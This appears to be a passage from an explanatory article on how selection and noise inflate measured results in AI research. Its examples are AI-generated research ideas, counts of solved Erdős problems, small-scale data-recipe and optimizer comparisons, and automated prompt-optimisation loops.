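The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and each difference is statistically significant (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but none of these leads is significant when each idea counts as one data point (p = 0.175 for the overall score). When every review counts separately, the human ideas lead significantly on everything except novelty, but four reviews of one project are not independent evidence of whether AI or human ideas are better. The AI ideas clearly lost their early lead, but it is uncertain whether they ended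 up worse than the human ideas.

Neither group scored well. On the reviewers' form, an overall score of 3 means a clear rejection from a major AI conference, and a 4 means the work is acceptable but not good enough for one.

Within each group, the early scores barely predicted which ideas would succeed. For effectiveness, the correlation between the scores before and after was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For the overall score, it was −0.09 and 0.16. The correlation for excitement among the AI ideas stands out most, at −0.32, but with 24 ideas, chance can easily produce values up to about 0.4 in either direction. So there is no good evidence that exciting ideas turn out worse.

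These correlations are more informative than the NIH ones in one respect, because the projects included ideas that reviewers had scored low. Range restriction on the reviewers' scores is therefore a poor explanation for the weak results. Noise is a better one, because each proposal had only two to four reviews, from people who barely agreed, and this would hide much of any real relationship. For effectiveness among the AI ideas, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54.

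### Luck and missing projects

Regression to the mean does not by itself explain the fall in the AI ideas' scores, because nobody picked these ideas for scoring well. The model and the team chose them before any reviewer saw them, and the lottery did not depend on the reviewers' scores. An overly generous score did not improve an idea's chance of being carried out, so generous and harsh errors should roughly cancel out in the averages.

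However, the draw was somewhat uneven. The AI ideas that participants carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the earlier study. The human ideas they carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 in the earlier study. The difference for the AI ideas is larger than a random draw would usually produce, perhaps because participants chose their topics, and part of it may have arisen because reviewers happened to score these ideas too high.

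But regression to the mean can only take a group back to its own average. If the imbalance was entirely luck, the AI ideas should have fallen to about 5.5 and the human ideas should have risen to 5.1. The AI ideas ended at 4.13 and the human ideas at 4.78, about 1.4 and 0.3 points lower than luck in the first round of reviews can explain.

Survivorship bias is another possible problem, because only 43 of the 66 people who joined the study finished. Si and colleagues report that one person left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others for personal reasons. People may be quicker to find a personal reason to leave when a project is going badly. Participants could also publish the work as their own, so those with good results had an extra reason to finish. If dropouts did have worse results, the finished projects look better than the full set would have, and the true fall in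 scores was larger than reported.

Dropouts could explain the gap between human and AI ideas only if the missing projects differed implausibly between the two groups. If 12 of the 23 missing projects were AI ideas, and the missing human ideas were typical, those 12 would each have had to gain about 3.6 points for effectiveness, on a ten-point scale, for the AI ideas' average fall to match that of the human ideas.

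The people who carried out AI ideas also worked fewer hours than the other group, an average of 94 compared with 113. This may have hurt their projects a little, but it may also be a result of the ideas, since a method that plainly isn't working takes less time to write up. Reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good and their projects as about equally faithful to the original proposals.

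### What a proposal does not reveal

Si and colleagues attribute much of the fall in scores to a change in what reviewers could judge. They sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that people reading proposals seldom discussed the experimental design and often assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". People reading the finished papers almost always discussed the results, and noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked.

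The stricter standard surely explains part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores, but it can't explain all of it, because the human ideas went through the same change and kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The human ideas' overall score did fall by 0.63, which may be roughly the effect of the stricter standard, but the AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98. The standard can account for that larger drop only if the AI proposals had more of the weaknesses that become visible once someone has run the experiments.

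One reason might be that language models are good at writing ideas that read well. They learn about research largely from published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked, so they may learn what a successful proposal looks like without learning to tell which proposals will succeed. This would be a stable skill at the proxy rather than luck.

The team had rewritten all the proposals in one style, and in a small check experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones, so any advantage must have come from the content rather than polished prose. The AI proposals were longer, at 1,186 words on average against 902, and were sometimes too ambitious for the participants to carry out in full. Six of the 24 called for people to judge the results, for example native speakers of several languages, and in at least one case this was a major reason for the reviewers' excitement. The participants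 switched to automatic scoring to save time and money, and none of the human ideas needed this change. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. But when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, the average fall in effectiveness was 1.92 instead of 1.88, so overambitious evaluation plans don't explain the fall.

Two later papers offer some evidence that text can earn a high score without describing a better project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) used 26 pairs, each containing a version of an idea that had been carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge given only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. This evidence is modest because the judge did not prefer the rewrite in most pairs, and some of the rewrites might have worked.

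In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) used one small language model both to write research ideas and to score them. None of the raw ideas reached the threshold for a strong proposal, even after reranking. After the model expanded and revised them, more than 20 distinct ideas per run reached it. The scoring rules reward proposals that name a dataset, a metric and a baseline, all of which a revision can add without improving the underlying method. Nobody ran any of these projects, and Zhang claims only that the proposals scored better.

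The problem seems more likely to come from the model that generates the ideas than from the ranker that picks among them, since a ranker that barely agrees with reviewers can't have selected strongly for what impresses them. Si's hand-picking may also have contributed. The AI ideas that participants carried out averaged 5.78 for novelty and 5.38 for overall quality, which is closer to the hand-picked list (5.78 and 5.32) than to the ranker's list (5.62 and 4.83). Many of them probably came from the hand-picked list, and so had passed an extra screen based on how they read to an expert. Carrying out a random sample of the model's unranked ideas alongside the shortlist would test the effect of selection directly. If both groups' scores fell by the same amount, selection could not be the cause.

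These findings don't give a good estimate for current systems, because the ideas came from a mid-2024 model and concerned only prompting, and newer models may be better at judging what will work.

### Screening ideas by running them

If proposals are such a poor guide, one response is to run every idea. This was too expensive in 2025, when each idea took about 100 hours of human labour. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs many experiments in parallel and returns the results. They tried it on the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text and on the later training that adapts the model to particular tasks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same system and reports that it could carry out over 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models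 on the initial-training problem. That figure is the share of ideas that ran, whether or not they improved anything.

Si and colleagues then used the results to look for better ideas in two ways. The first was an evolutionary search, in which the model proposed new ideas based on how earlier ones had performed. It often came up with meaningful changes to the training method, but progress tended to level off early. The second was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more ideas like those that scored well. This raised the average result but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas. That was disappointing because a research team can discard bad ideas and needs only a few excellent ones.

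Running the ideas shows whether a method works in a given experiment, but it doesn't remove selection effects. A team that runs hundreds of ideas and reports the best result is still likely to overestimate how good that idea is, an effect known as the winner's curse. And if complicated ideas break the automated coding step more often than simple ones, fewer of them will appear in the results, and a researcher who looks only at the completed runs could wrongly conclude that simple ideas are better.

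### Solved problems and uncounted attempts

All these experiments began with a known number of ideas, but public claims about AI research often omit that number. Mathematics is a clear example because a computer can check a proof. A verified proof is not the result of a lucky measurement, so the usual winner's curse does not arise. However, a list of solved problems can still mislead if nobody knows how many attempts failed.

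The best-known examples involve the hundreds of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a new database of AI attempts at them. The database showed a success rate of 1 to 2%, with the successes concentrated among easier problems. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had failed on other major problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many.

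Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, then gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. To succeed, a model had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

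Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved five of the conjectures at least once across all attempts. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five, but solved two of them in only one of three attempts each. All 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 per solution in the fixed-budget run.

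The same model on the same problems therefore has a success rate of 3% or 7%, depending on which attempts count. The lower figure excludes a third conjecture that GPT-6 Astra solved during the fixed-budget run. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because they later learned that the attempt had cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its own. The 17 include every success by anyone, after any number of attempts and at any cost, so they can't be compared with the 2 solved in the fixed-budget run or used to estimate a model's chance of solving the next problem.

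## Small training runs used to choose what to scale up

A research idea about prompting took one person about 100 hours to carry out. Testing an idea about how to train a large language model can cost as much as training the model itself, so developers usually compare the options in small models and then use the best one in a single large training run. They choose training data, architectures and optimizers this way. An *optimizer* is the rule for updating a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

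Small runs save a lot of compute because the compute a run needs grows with the square of the model's size, if the amount of training text grows in proportion to that size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or 1,024 models with 34 million.

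Developers almost never train the rejected options at full size, because each would cost as much to train as the winner and produce a model that nobody intends to use. Those who say that their small runs are reliable therefore tend to point to a large model that turned out well. That shows the chosen option was good, but a rejected one might have been better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, addressed this gap by training the rejected options too.

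### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

Magnusson's team, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, compared 25 *data recipes*, which are ways of collecting, filtering and mixing the text that a model learns from. Some were well-known public collections, and others were variants, such as a collection without its Reddit posts or one cut down to the 10% of documents that scored highest on a quality filter. The team trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three *random seeds* for each combination. A seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the text. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the smaller sizes, the team stopped the runs with the second and third seeds early to save money.

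To measure how well small models predict large ones, the team used *decision accuracy*:

decision accuracy = pairs of recipes that the small models rank correctly / all pairs of recipes

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. The correct ranking is the order of the recipes at 1 billion parameters, measured by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests over the three seeds.

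Ranking the recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. A run of that size needs about 2% of the computing of a run at 1 billion parameters, so a developer could try all 25 recipes with about half the computing of a single large run.

The team also tried *scaling laws*, formulas that describe how a model's error falls as training uses more computing. Their standard version was

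L(C) = A / C^α + E

where C is the amount of computing, L is the model's error in predicting text, and E is the error that would remain however much computing the developer used. A second formula, an S-shaped curve, converts this error into accuracy on a test. A developer fits both to several small models for each recipe, extends the curves to the planned size, and picks the recipe with the highest predicted accuracy.

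None of the eight versions of curve fitting that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than ranking recipes at a single size with the same amount of computing. In principle, curves should work better because they can show that a recipe in second place is improving faster and will overtake the leader. The fitted curves did cross often, but the team says it is hard to tell real crossings from noise. Even when the standard version used every size below 1 billion parameters, its predictions of final accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average. An error that was the same for every recipe wouldn't affect the ranking, but errors that differ between recipes can easily outweigh a small difference in quality.

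Decision accuracy also depended heavily on the test. Tiny models were enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, beat guessing only when they came from partly trained models of the full size. For some tests, measuring something other than accuracy in the small models improved the predictions. Small models get almost no programming problems right, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the data, but the probability they assign to the correct answer still varies. Ranking by that probability raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from about chance to 80%, though it didn't help with two mathematics tests.

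Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models in *Signal and Noise* to study why some tests are better guides than others. For each test, they measured the gap between the best and worst models and divided it by the spread in scores among the last few saved copies of a single model in training. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the gap nor the spread was much use alone. The spread can be large. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, scores for the last 30 saved copies of a model with 1 billion parameters differed by up to 1.7 points. Averaging the scores of several copies led to better decisions, and so did dropping the noisiest parts of a test, even when that removed more than half the questions.

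### Accuracy among close finalists

A decision accuracy of 80% is an average over all pairs of recipes, and many pairs are easy to rank. For example, the 25 recipes include C4, a collection of web text from 2019 cleaned with simple rules, and DCLM-Baseline, whose makers tested many filters to find the best. A developer seldom needs a small training run to choose between two such recipes. The difficult choice comes later, between two or three variants that have all done well.

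The score model from the first section gives a rough idea of how much harder that choice is. Suppose the recipes' true quality, here their performance at 1 billion parameters, follows a normal curve, and each small run adds independent noise. A decision accuracy of 80% then corresponds to a reliability of about 0.65, and the accuracy for a given pair depends on how far apart the two recipes are:

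| True gap between two recipes, in standard deviations of the pool | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% |

If a developer picks the five recipes with the best small-run scores out of 25, those scores will correctly rank only about two thirds of the pairs among the five, because the selection has narrowed the range of scores (range restriction).

Choosing the wrong one of two close finalists also sacrifices little performance. In the same model, the recipe with the best small-run score is often not the best one, but on average it delivers 81% of the best recipe's improvement over a typical recipe. So a decision accuracy of 80% is quite good for a developer who wants a strong recipe, but much less so for a researcher who wants to know which of two leading recipes is better.

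Even full-size runs may not settle that question. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most tests, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe but different seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Suppose the recipes' true accuracies on one test have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 25 would then lead the second best by about 1.3 points on average. With the full 2 points of noise, one large run of each would rank two recipes that far apart correctly only 68% of the time, and averaging over three seeds would raise that to 79%. Two points is the upper end of what the team saw, and an average over ten tests should be less noisy. Still, some neighbouring recipes in DataDecide's own final ranking are probably in the wrong order, so even a perfect prediction method would score below 100%.

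Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report a more favourable result in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The small and large models' errors were highly correlated across the datasets, although the small models used 175 times less computing. The small models were informative even on tests where they did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two of the six kinds of test text.

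But six of the ten sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and sources this different are easy to tell apart. A correlation gets stronger as the candidates vary more, so this result is weak evidence about choosing between two good mixtures of web text.

Both studies also stop at about 1 billion parameters. The large models are about 7 times the size of the small ones in DataDecide and about 13 times in the comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues. Developers of leading models make much larger jumps, and neither study can show how far decision accuracy falls as the jump grows.

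### A fixed setting can favour one recipe

More seeds would deal with the noise, but small runs can also mislead in ways that repetition doesn't reveal. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies often divide the work. A data team trains a small model on each recipe with identical settings, because that seems fair, and recommends the winner. A training team then tunes the large model's settings to suit that recipe. The data team has therefore picked the recipe that does best with those identical settings, but the company wanted the one that does best after tuning.

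The setting that mattered most was the *learning rate*, the size of the step that the optimizer takes at each update. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best, and ran three random seeds of each setup. The original DCLM gave better results at the lower rate, both in predicting text and on question-answering tests, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

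A simplified version of their explanation considers a single update. The update changes the model's error on the validation text (text held back for checking the model) by roughly

−η × a + ½ × η² × b

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose one recipe has a = 1 and b = 6, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first reduces the error more, by 0.0425 against 0.040. With a rate of 0.15, the second does, by 0.090 against 0.0825. Neither result involves any luck, and a repeat with new seeds would confirm whichever one the data team had happened to get.

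Tuning every recipe separately would solve this, but it takes many more training runs. Wang and colleagues instead suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The η² term then almost disappears, so the ranking depends mainly on a. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the large models for each one, in a project that took over 20,000 training runs. The correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 for all three kinds of small model with ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 with low rates. If scores follow a normal curve, this means decision accuracy rose from at most roughly 78% to at least roughly 88%.

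This simple change helps considerably, but it makes the choice of validation text more important. Wang and colleagues explain that at very low learning rates, the ranking depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the validation text. Their main validation text came from a collection called the Pile, and 10 of the 23 recipes were mixtures of parts of the Pile. Low rates also improved the predictions for most of the question-answering tests, so the improvement doesn't come only from matching the Pile to itself. But if a team's validation text represents its goals badly, the team could get a very stable ranking of recipes by the wrong quality.

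Wang and colleagues also criticise DataDecide, which chose a learning rate for each model size but not for each recipe. If a recipe happens to suit those settings, it may do well at both 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and the rankings at the two sizes will agree for a reason that tuning would remove. The 80% figure measures how well small models predict large ones when neither is tuned for its data.

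### How much tuning a small model needs

Small models are much harder to tune than large ones. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained models with many random combinations of settings and counted how many came close to the best result. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. So a researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. If the researcher compares two architectures at the smaller size with four tries each, the result may depend mostly on which one happened to get good settings.

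The usual check, repeating the winning run with a new seed, does not detect luck in the search for settings, because the repeated run keeps the same settings and therefore the same advantage. The researcher would have to repeat the search for both architectures to show that the advantage came from chance.

The same problem can hide scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, a range in which earlier researchers had found such laws unreliable. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, it was still too irregular to estimate. With 64, it appeared clearly but predicted larger models poorly. It became accurate only with 256. By the team's cost figures, these models are so small that 256 runs at each of four sizes in this range would cost about a third as much as one run at 1 billion parameters.

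Even a well-tuned scaling law is risky to extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested. When the team fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near those sizes but diverged beyond them. The differences came mostly from E, the error that would remain with unlimited computing. Small models' errors are too far above E to give a reliable estimate of it, but at a large enough size, E determines which candidate the formula predicts will do best.

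The team ran into this problem when it tested its method on an old dispute about architecture. Language models contain layers that keep their internal values in a stable range, and designers disagreed for years over whether to put these before or after each main block of computation. Putting them before, which is now standard practice, did better in the team's small runs. But the fitted curves predicted that putting them after would eventually do better if each design had its own E, though not if the two shared one. The team chose the standard design because it was easier to tune and did better over the range they had measured. Those are sensible reasons, but the team already knew the accepted answer, and a dispute that is still open would be a stronger test.

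The method does not work for choosing data either. It relies on the finding that models with the same error in predicting text have about the same abilities, which holds only if they learned from the same data. A data recipe can lower the error on one kind of text without making the model better at anything else.

### Optimizers that have already passed publication

Optimizers go through a different kind of screening before they reach a developer. Researchers try many new optimizers in small models and publish those that beat AdamW, the standard choice for language models for years. Nobody knows how many attempts failed for each one published. A developer who reads the literature therefore sees the optimizers that passed this screening, most of which are claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster.

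Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying the amount of training text. At the smaller sizes, they tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time, keeping changes that clearly reduced the error, and continuing until nothing helped. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. They measured speed by how much text each optimizer needed to reach the same error, so an optimizer is 1.4 times as fast as AdamW if AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text.

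No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For the models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were about 1.1 times as fast, and this speedup no longer led to better scores on other tests. After the longest training runs, the average score over ten tests was 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives.

Much of the difference between the claims and the retest came from AdamW's settings. Several papers had compared their optimizer with AdamW at the learning rate that OpenAI used for small versions of GPT-3 in 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast only because its inventors had tuned it but not AdamW.

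Even careful researchers can use a weak baseline. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the baseline optimizer, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate. When the text was properly shuffled and AdamW used a higher rate, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters.

Publication probably makes this worse. A paper that claims a twofold gain attracts more attention than one that claims a 1.4-fold gain, and the easiest way to get a twofold gain is to have a weak baseline, intentionally or not. Wen and colleagues list the claims for ten published optimizers. The smallest, 1.4 times, is for Soap, whose inventors had tuned the AdamW baseline separately. Soap was among the fastest in the retest, but a developer who ranked the ten optimizers by their published claims would have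 put it last.

Some published gains hold up in new settings. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, tested six alternatives to AdamW on diffusion models, which produce text, molecules or images by gradually removing noise. Most of these optimizers had first done well on ordinary language models. The team tuned each optimizer with the same number of trial runs, each a fifth of the normal length. It then retrained the best settings at full length with three seeds and reported only those results, so lucky scores from the search could not inflate them.

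In 24 comparisons across the four tasks, the alternatives beat AdamW 6 times, lost 14 times, and were too close to call 4 times. Some of the wins were tiny, with differences of 0.1 to 0.3% on the molecule task, but on one text task Muon reduced *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the text, from 68.2 to 61.6. No alternative won on every task, so a developer couldn't safely adopt one based on its results on other tasks.

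Measured speed also depends on what researchers count. Wen and colleagues counted training text, reasoning that good software can keep the extra work per update below 10%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured time on one chip, using small models and the standard version of Muon's software. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time, and AdamW came out ahead on language, though Muon still led on images. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more. With settings picked at random from a fixed list, the expected loss of performance was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. These tests didn't cover large training runs spread over many chips, but they show that the ranking of two optimizers can change from one reasonable measure of efficiency to another.

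### Luck, weak baselines and real changes with size

An apparent gain in a small run can disappear at full size for several reasons, and each needs a different check. Repeating the run with new seeds tests whether the gain was luck, and tuning the method and baseline equally tests whether the baseline was weak. If a gain survives both checks but changes when tested in larger models, the method itself probably behaves differently at different sizes. Xin (2026) applied all three checks to a proposed improvement of Muon in *Tune the Baseline First*.

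The proposal was to weaken *weight decay*, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update to keep them from growing too large, towards the end of training. In very small models with the same settings for both versions, the new version reduced the error by 0.035 bits per byte of text. The older version would have needed 1.52 times as much computing to match it. The gain was 35 times the variation between random seeds, so luck was not a plausible explanation. But after Xin tuned both versions thoroughly, the gain fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, and the older version needed only 1.03 times as much computing to match it. More than 90% of the original gain came from poor settings for the older version, which repeating the runs with those settings would not have revealed.

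The small remaining gain appears to be real, since the new version won with all four seeds. It also seems to grow with the size of the model. Xin used a simpler method of tuning to compare three sizes, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each piece of text:

| Parameters in use | Gain with shared settings | Gain after tuning both | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
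| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The untuned and tuned comparisons therefore lead to opposite conclusions. A developer who looked only at the comparison with shared settings would wrongly conclude that the improvement shrinks in larger models, because the disadvantage of the older version's settings shrinks as models grow.

The growth is less certain than the loss of the first 90%. It is 0.0015 across the whole range of sizes, and the choice between the simpler and the more thorough tuning changed the result at the smallest size by 0.0010. Xin had only one seed at each of the two larger sizes, and some of the best settings at those sizes seemed to lie outside the range the study covered. Even the largest model is tiny, and Xin warns against extending the trend to larger ones.

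The retest by Wen and colleagues found the opposite trend for Muon as a whole. Its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew, and a scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that AdamW would be slightly better at 7 billion parameters. A weak baseline or luck is unlikely to explain the decline, because the team tuned both optimizers and saw the decline across several sizes. The prediction for 7 billion parameters is much weaker evidence, because it extends the fitted curve well beyond the largest model tested, and a small error in the curve could reverse it.

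Later results suggest the decline is not inevitable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant of Muon that keeps the overall size of the model's weight matrices fixed during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again had an advantage of about 10% over AdamW, while the variant was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW and its lead grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand in that comparison, so the first paper's doubt about the baseline could also apply here.

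The new variant starts slightly behind ordinary Muon and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Developers who stop unpromising runs early to save money would have rejected it. Wen and colleagues had seen similar reversals between other optimizers and recommended comparing optimizers only at the end of a complete run.

The optimizer that does better in initial training can also do worse in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of text used in initial training can change which optimizer leads in fine-tuning. In its models with 60 million parameters, Muon had a clear lead in initial training. A developer who chose an optimizer by that result alone could have picked the worse one for the finished product, even if the measurement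 was accurate and was made against a fair baseline at the right model size.

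## Programs that improve themselves by keeping the best-scoring change

Comparing data recipes or optimizers is slow because each one requires training a model. Changing the written instructions given to a trained language model takes minutes, and software can both propose the changes and choose among them. Such a program may choose dozens or hundreds of times, often using a small set of test questions, without a person checking any of the choices.

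### One round of the loop

Hu and Tang, whose formula for the winner's curse appeared in the first section, studied a simple version. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Each round then has four steps:

1. The program shows the model its current instruction, the *incumbent*, along with four questions that the model answered wrongly.
2. The model writes four new versions of the instruction.
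3. The program scores each version on a fixed set of questions, the *selection set*.
4. If the best new version scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

The next round uses the same selection set. Researchers call the rule in step 4 *greedy acceptance* because it accepts any measured gain, however small. The main runs lasted 20 rounds.

Most of the experiments used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For each task, Hu and Tang held out 600 questions for testing.

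### Reported gains and real gains

In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the held-out questions, including the ones the program rejected. Grant agencies lack this kind of record. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average proposal lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Larger models' proposals were little better.

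For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses in advance, drew 600 new held-out questions per task, and ran the loop eight times for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. The table compares the smallest and largest selection sets. The real gain is the final instruction's held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's, and the excess is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

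| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The most misleading runs were on Banking77, where the selection score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points but held-out accuracy did not improve.

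The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, though it required 16 times as much scoring. It made no detectable difference to the real gain on GSM8K, so a more accurate test doesn't guarantee a better result. It can help little if the model rarely proposes useful changes.

### Predicted and observed overstatement

Hu and Tang also checked whether a statistical model could predict how much an accepted change's measured gain would exceed its real gain. They adapted the score model from the first section to account for the error shared by the four proposals in a round. They also limited it to changes the program accepted, which raises the expected overstatement.

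The model's inputs were the average and spread of the proposals' true effects, taken from separate pilot runs, and the noise, which Hu and Tang estimated from how the instructions' answers differed across questions. The model strictly applies only to the first round, before the program has used the selection set to choose anything. For later rounds, the predictions in the table assume that the questions were new, although the program had already used them.

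| Questions in selection set | First round, predicted | First round, observed | Later rounds, predicted | Later rounds, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The first-round averages match well, but the model's predictions for single settings can be far off. With 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 5.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, where the observed figure was 1.9, and 7.0 points on Banking77, where the observed figure was 12.9. Large errors are unsurprising because these settings had only six and four accepted changes, but they also show that the match between the averages, 9.0 and 9.1, is partly luck. The 95% interval for the difference between the averages runs from about −3 to +4 points. Hu and Tang conclude that the model is right on average, but don't claim that it can predict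 the overstatement in a particular setting.

### How large a gain should count

If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck than progress. The score model gives the smallest gain worth accepting. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, V the variance of the true effects, and N the variance of the noise. By the formula from the first section, a proposal with a measured gain of d has an expected true gain of

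μ + h² × (d − μ), where h² = V / (V + N)

The program should accept the change only if this is positive. Rearranging gives

d > −μ × (1 − h²) / h²

and because (1 − h²) / h² equals N / V, the threshold is

−μ × N / V

The threshold rises when proposals are more harmful on average or the test is noisier, and falls when proposals differ more in true quality. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms.

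In the pilot runs of the larger model on TREC, proposals after the first round had an average effect of −7.2 points and a standard deviation of 7.2, so the variance V is about 52. If each question adds a noise variance of 0.1, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured, the noise with 16 questions has a variance of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The threshold for accepting a proposal is therefore 7.2 × 62.5 / 52, or about 8.7 points. One question is worth 6.25 points, so a proposal that gets one more question right than the incumbent should be rejected, because its expected true effect is −1.1 points. A proposal that gets two more right has a measured gain of 12.5 points and an expected true gain of 1.7.

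With 256 questions the threshold is only 0.54 points, which is still between one and two questions. The threshold, counted in questions, stays the same because doubling the selection set halves both the noise variance and the number of points each question is worth.

The formula can also give a negative threshold. In the same pilot, first-round proposals helped by 4.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the program should accept the best one even if it scores up to 13 points below the incumbent. In practice, Hu and Tang required a positive measured gain, because an early version of one of their rules had misestimated the spread of true effects and accepted changes with measured losses.

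The calculation assumes that the proposals' errors are independent, that the questions are new, and that only the current decision matters. But the program reuses its questions, and each decision affects later ones.

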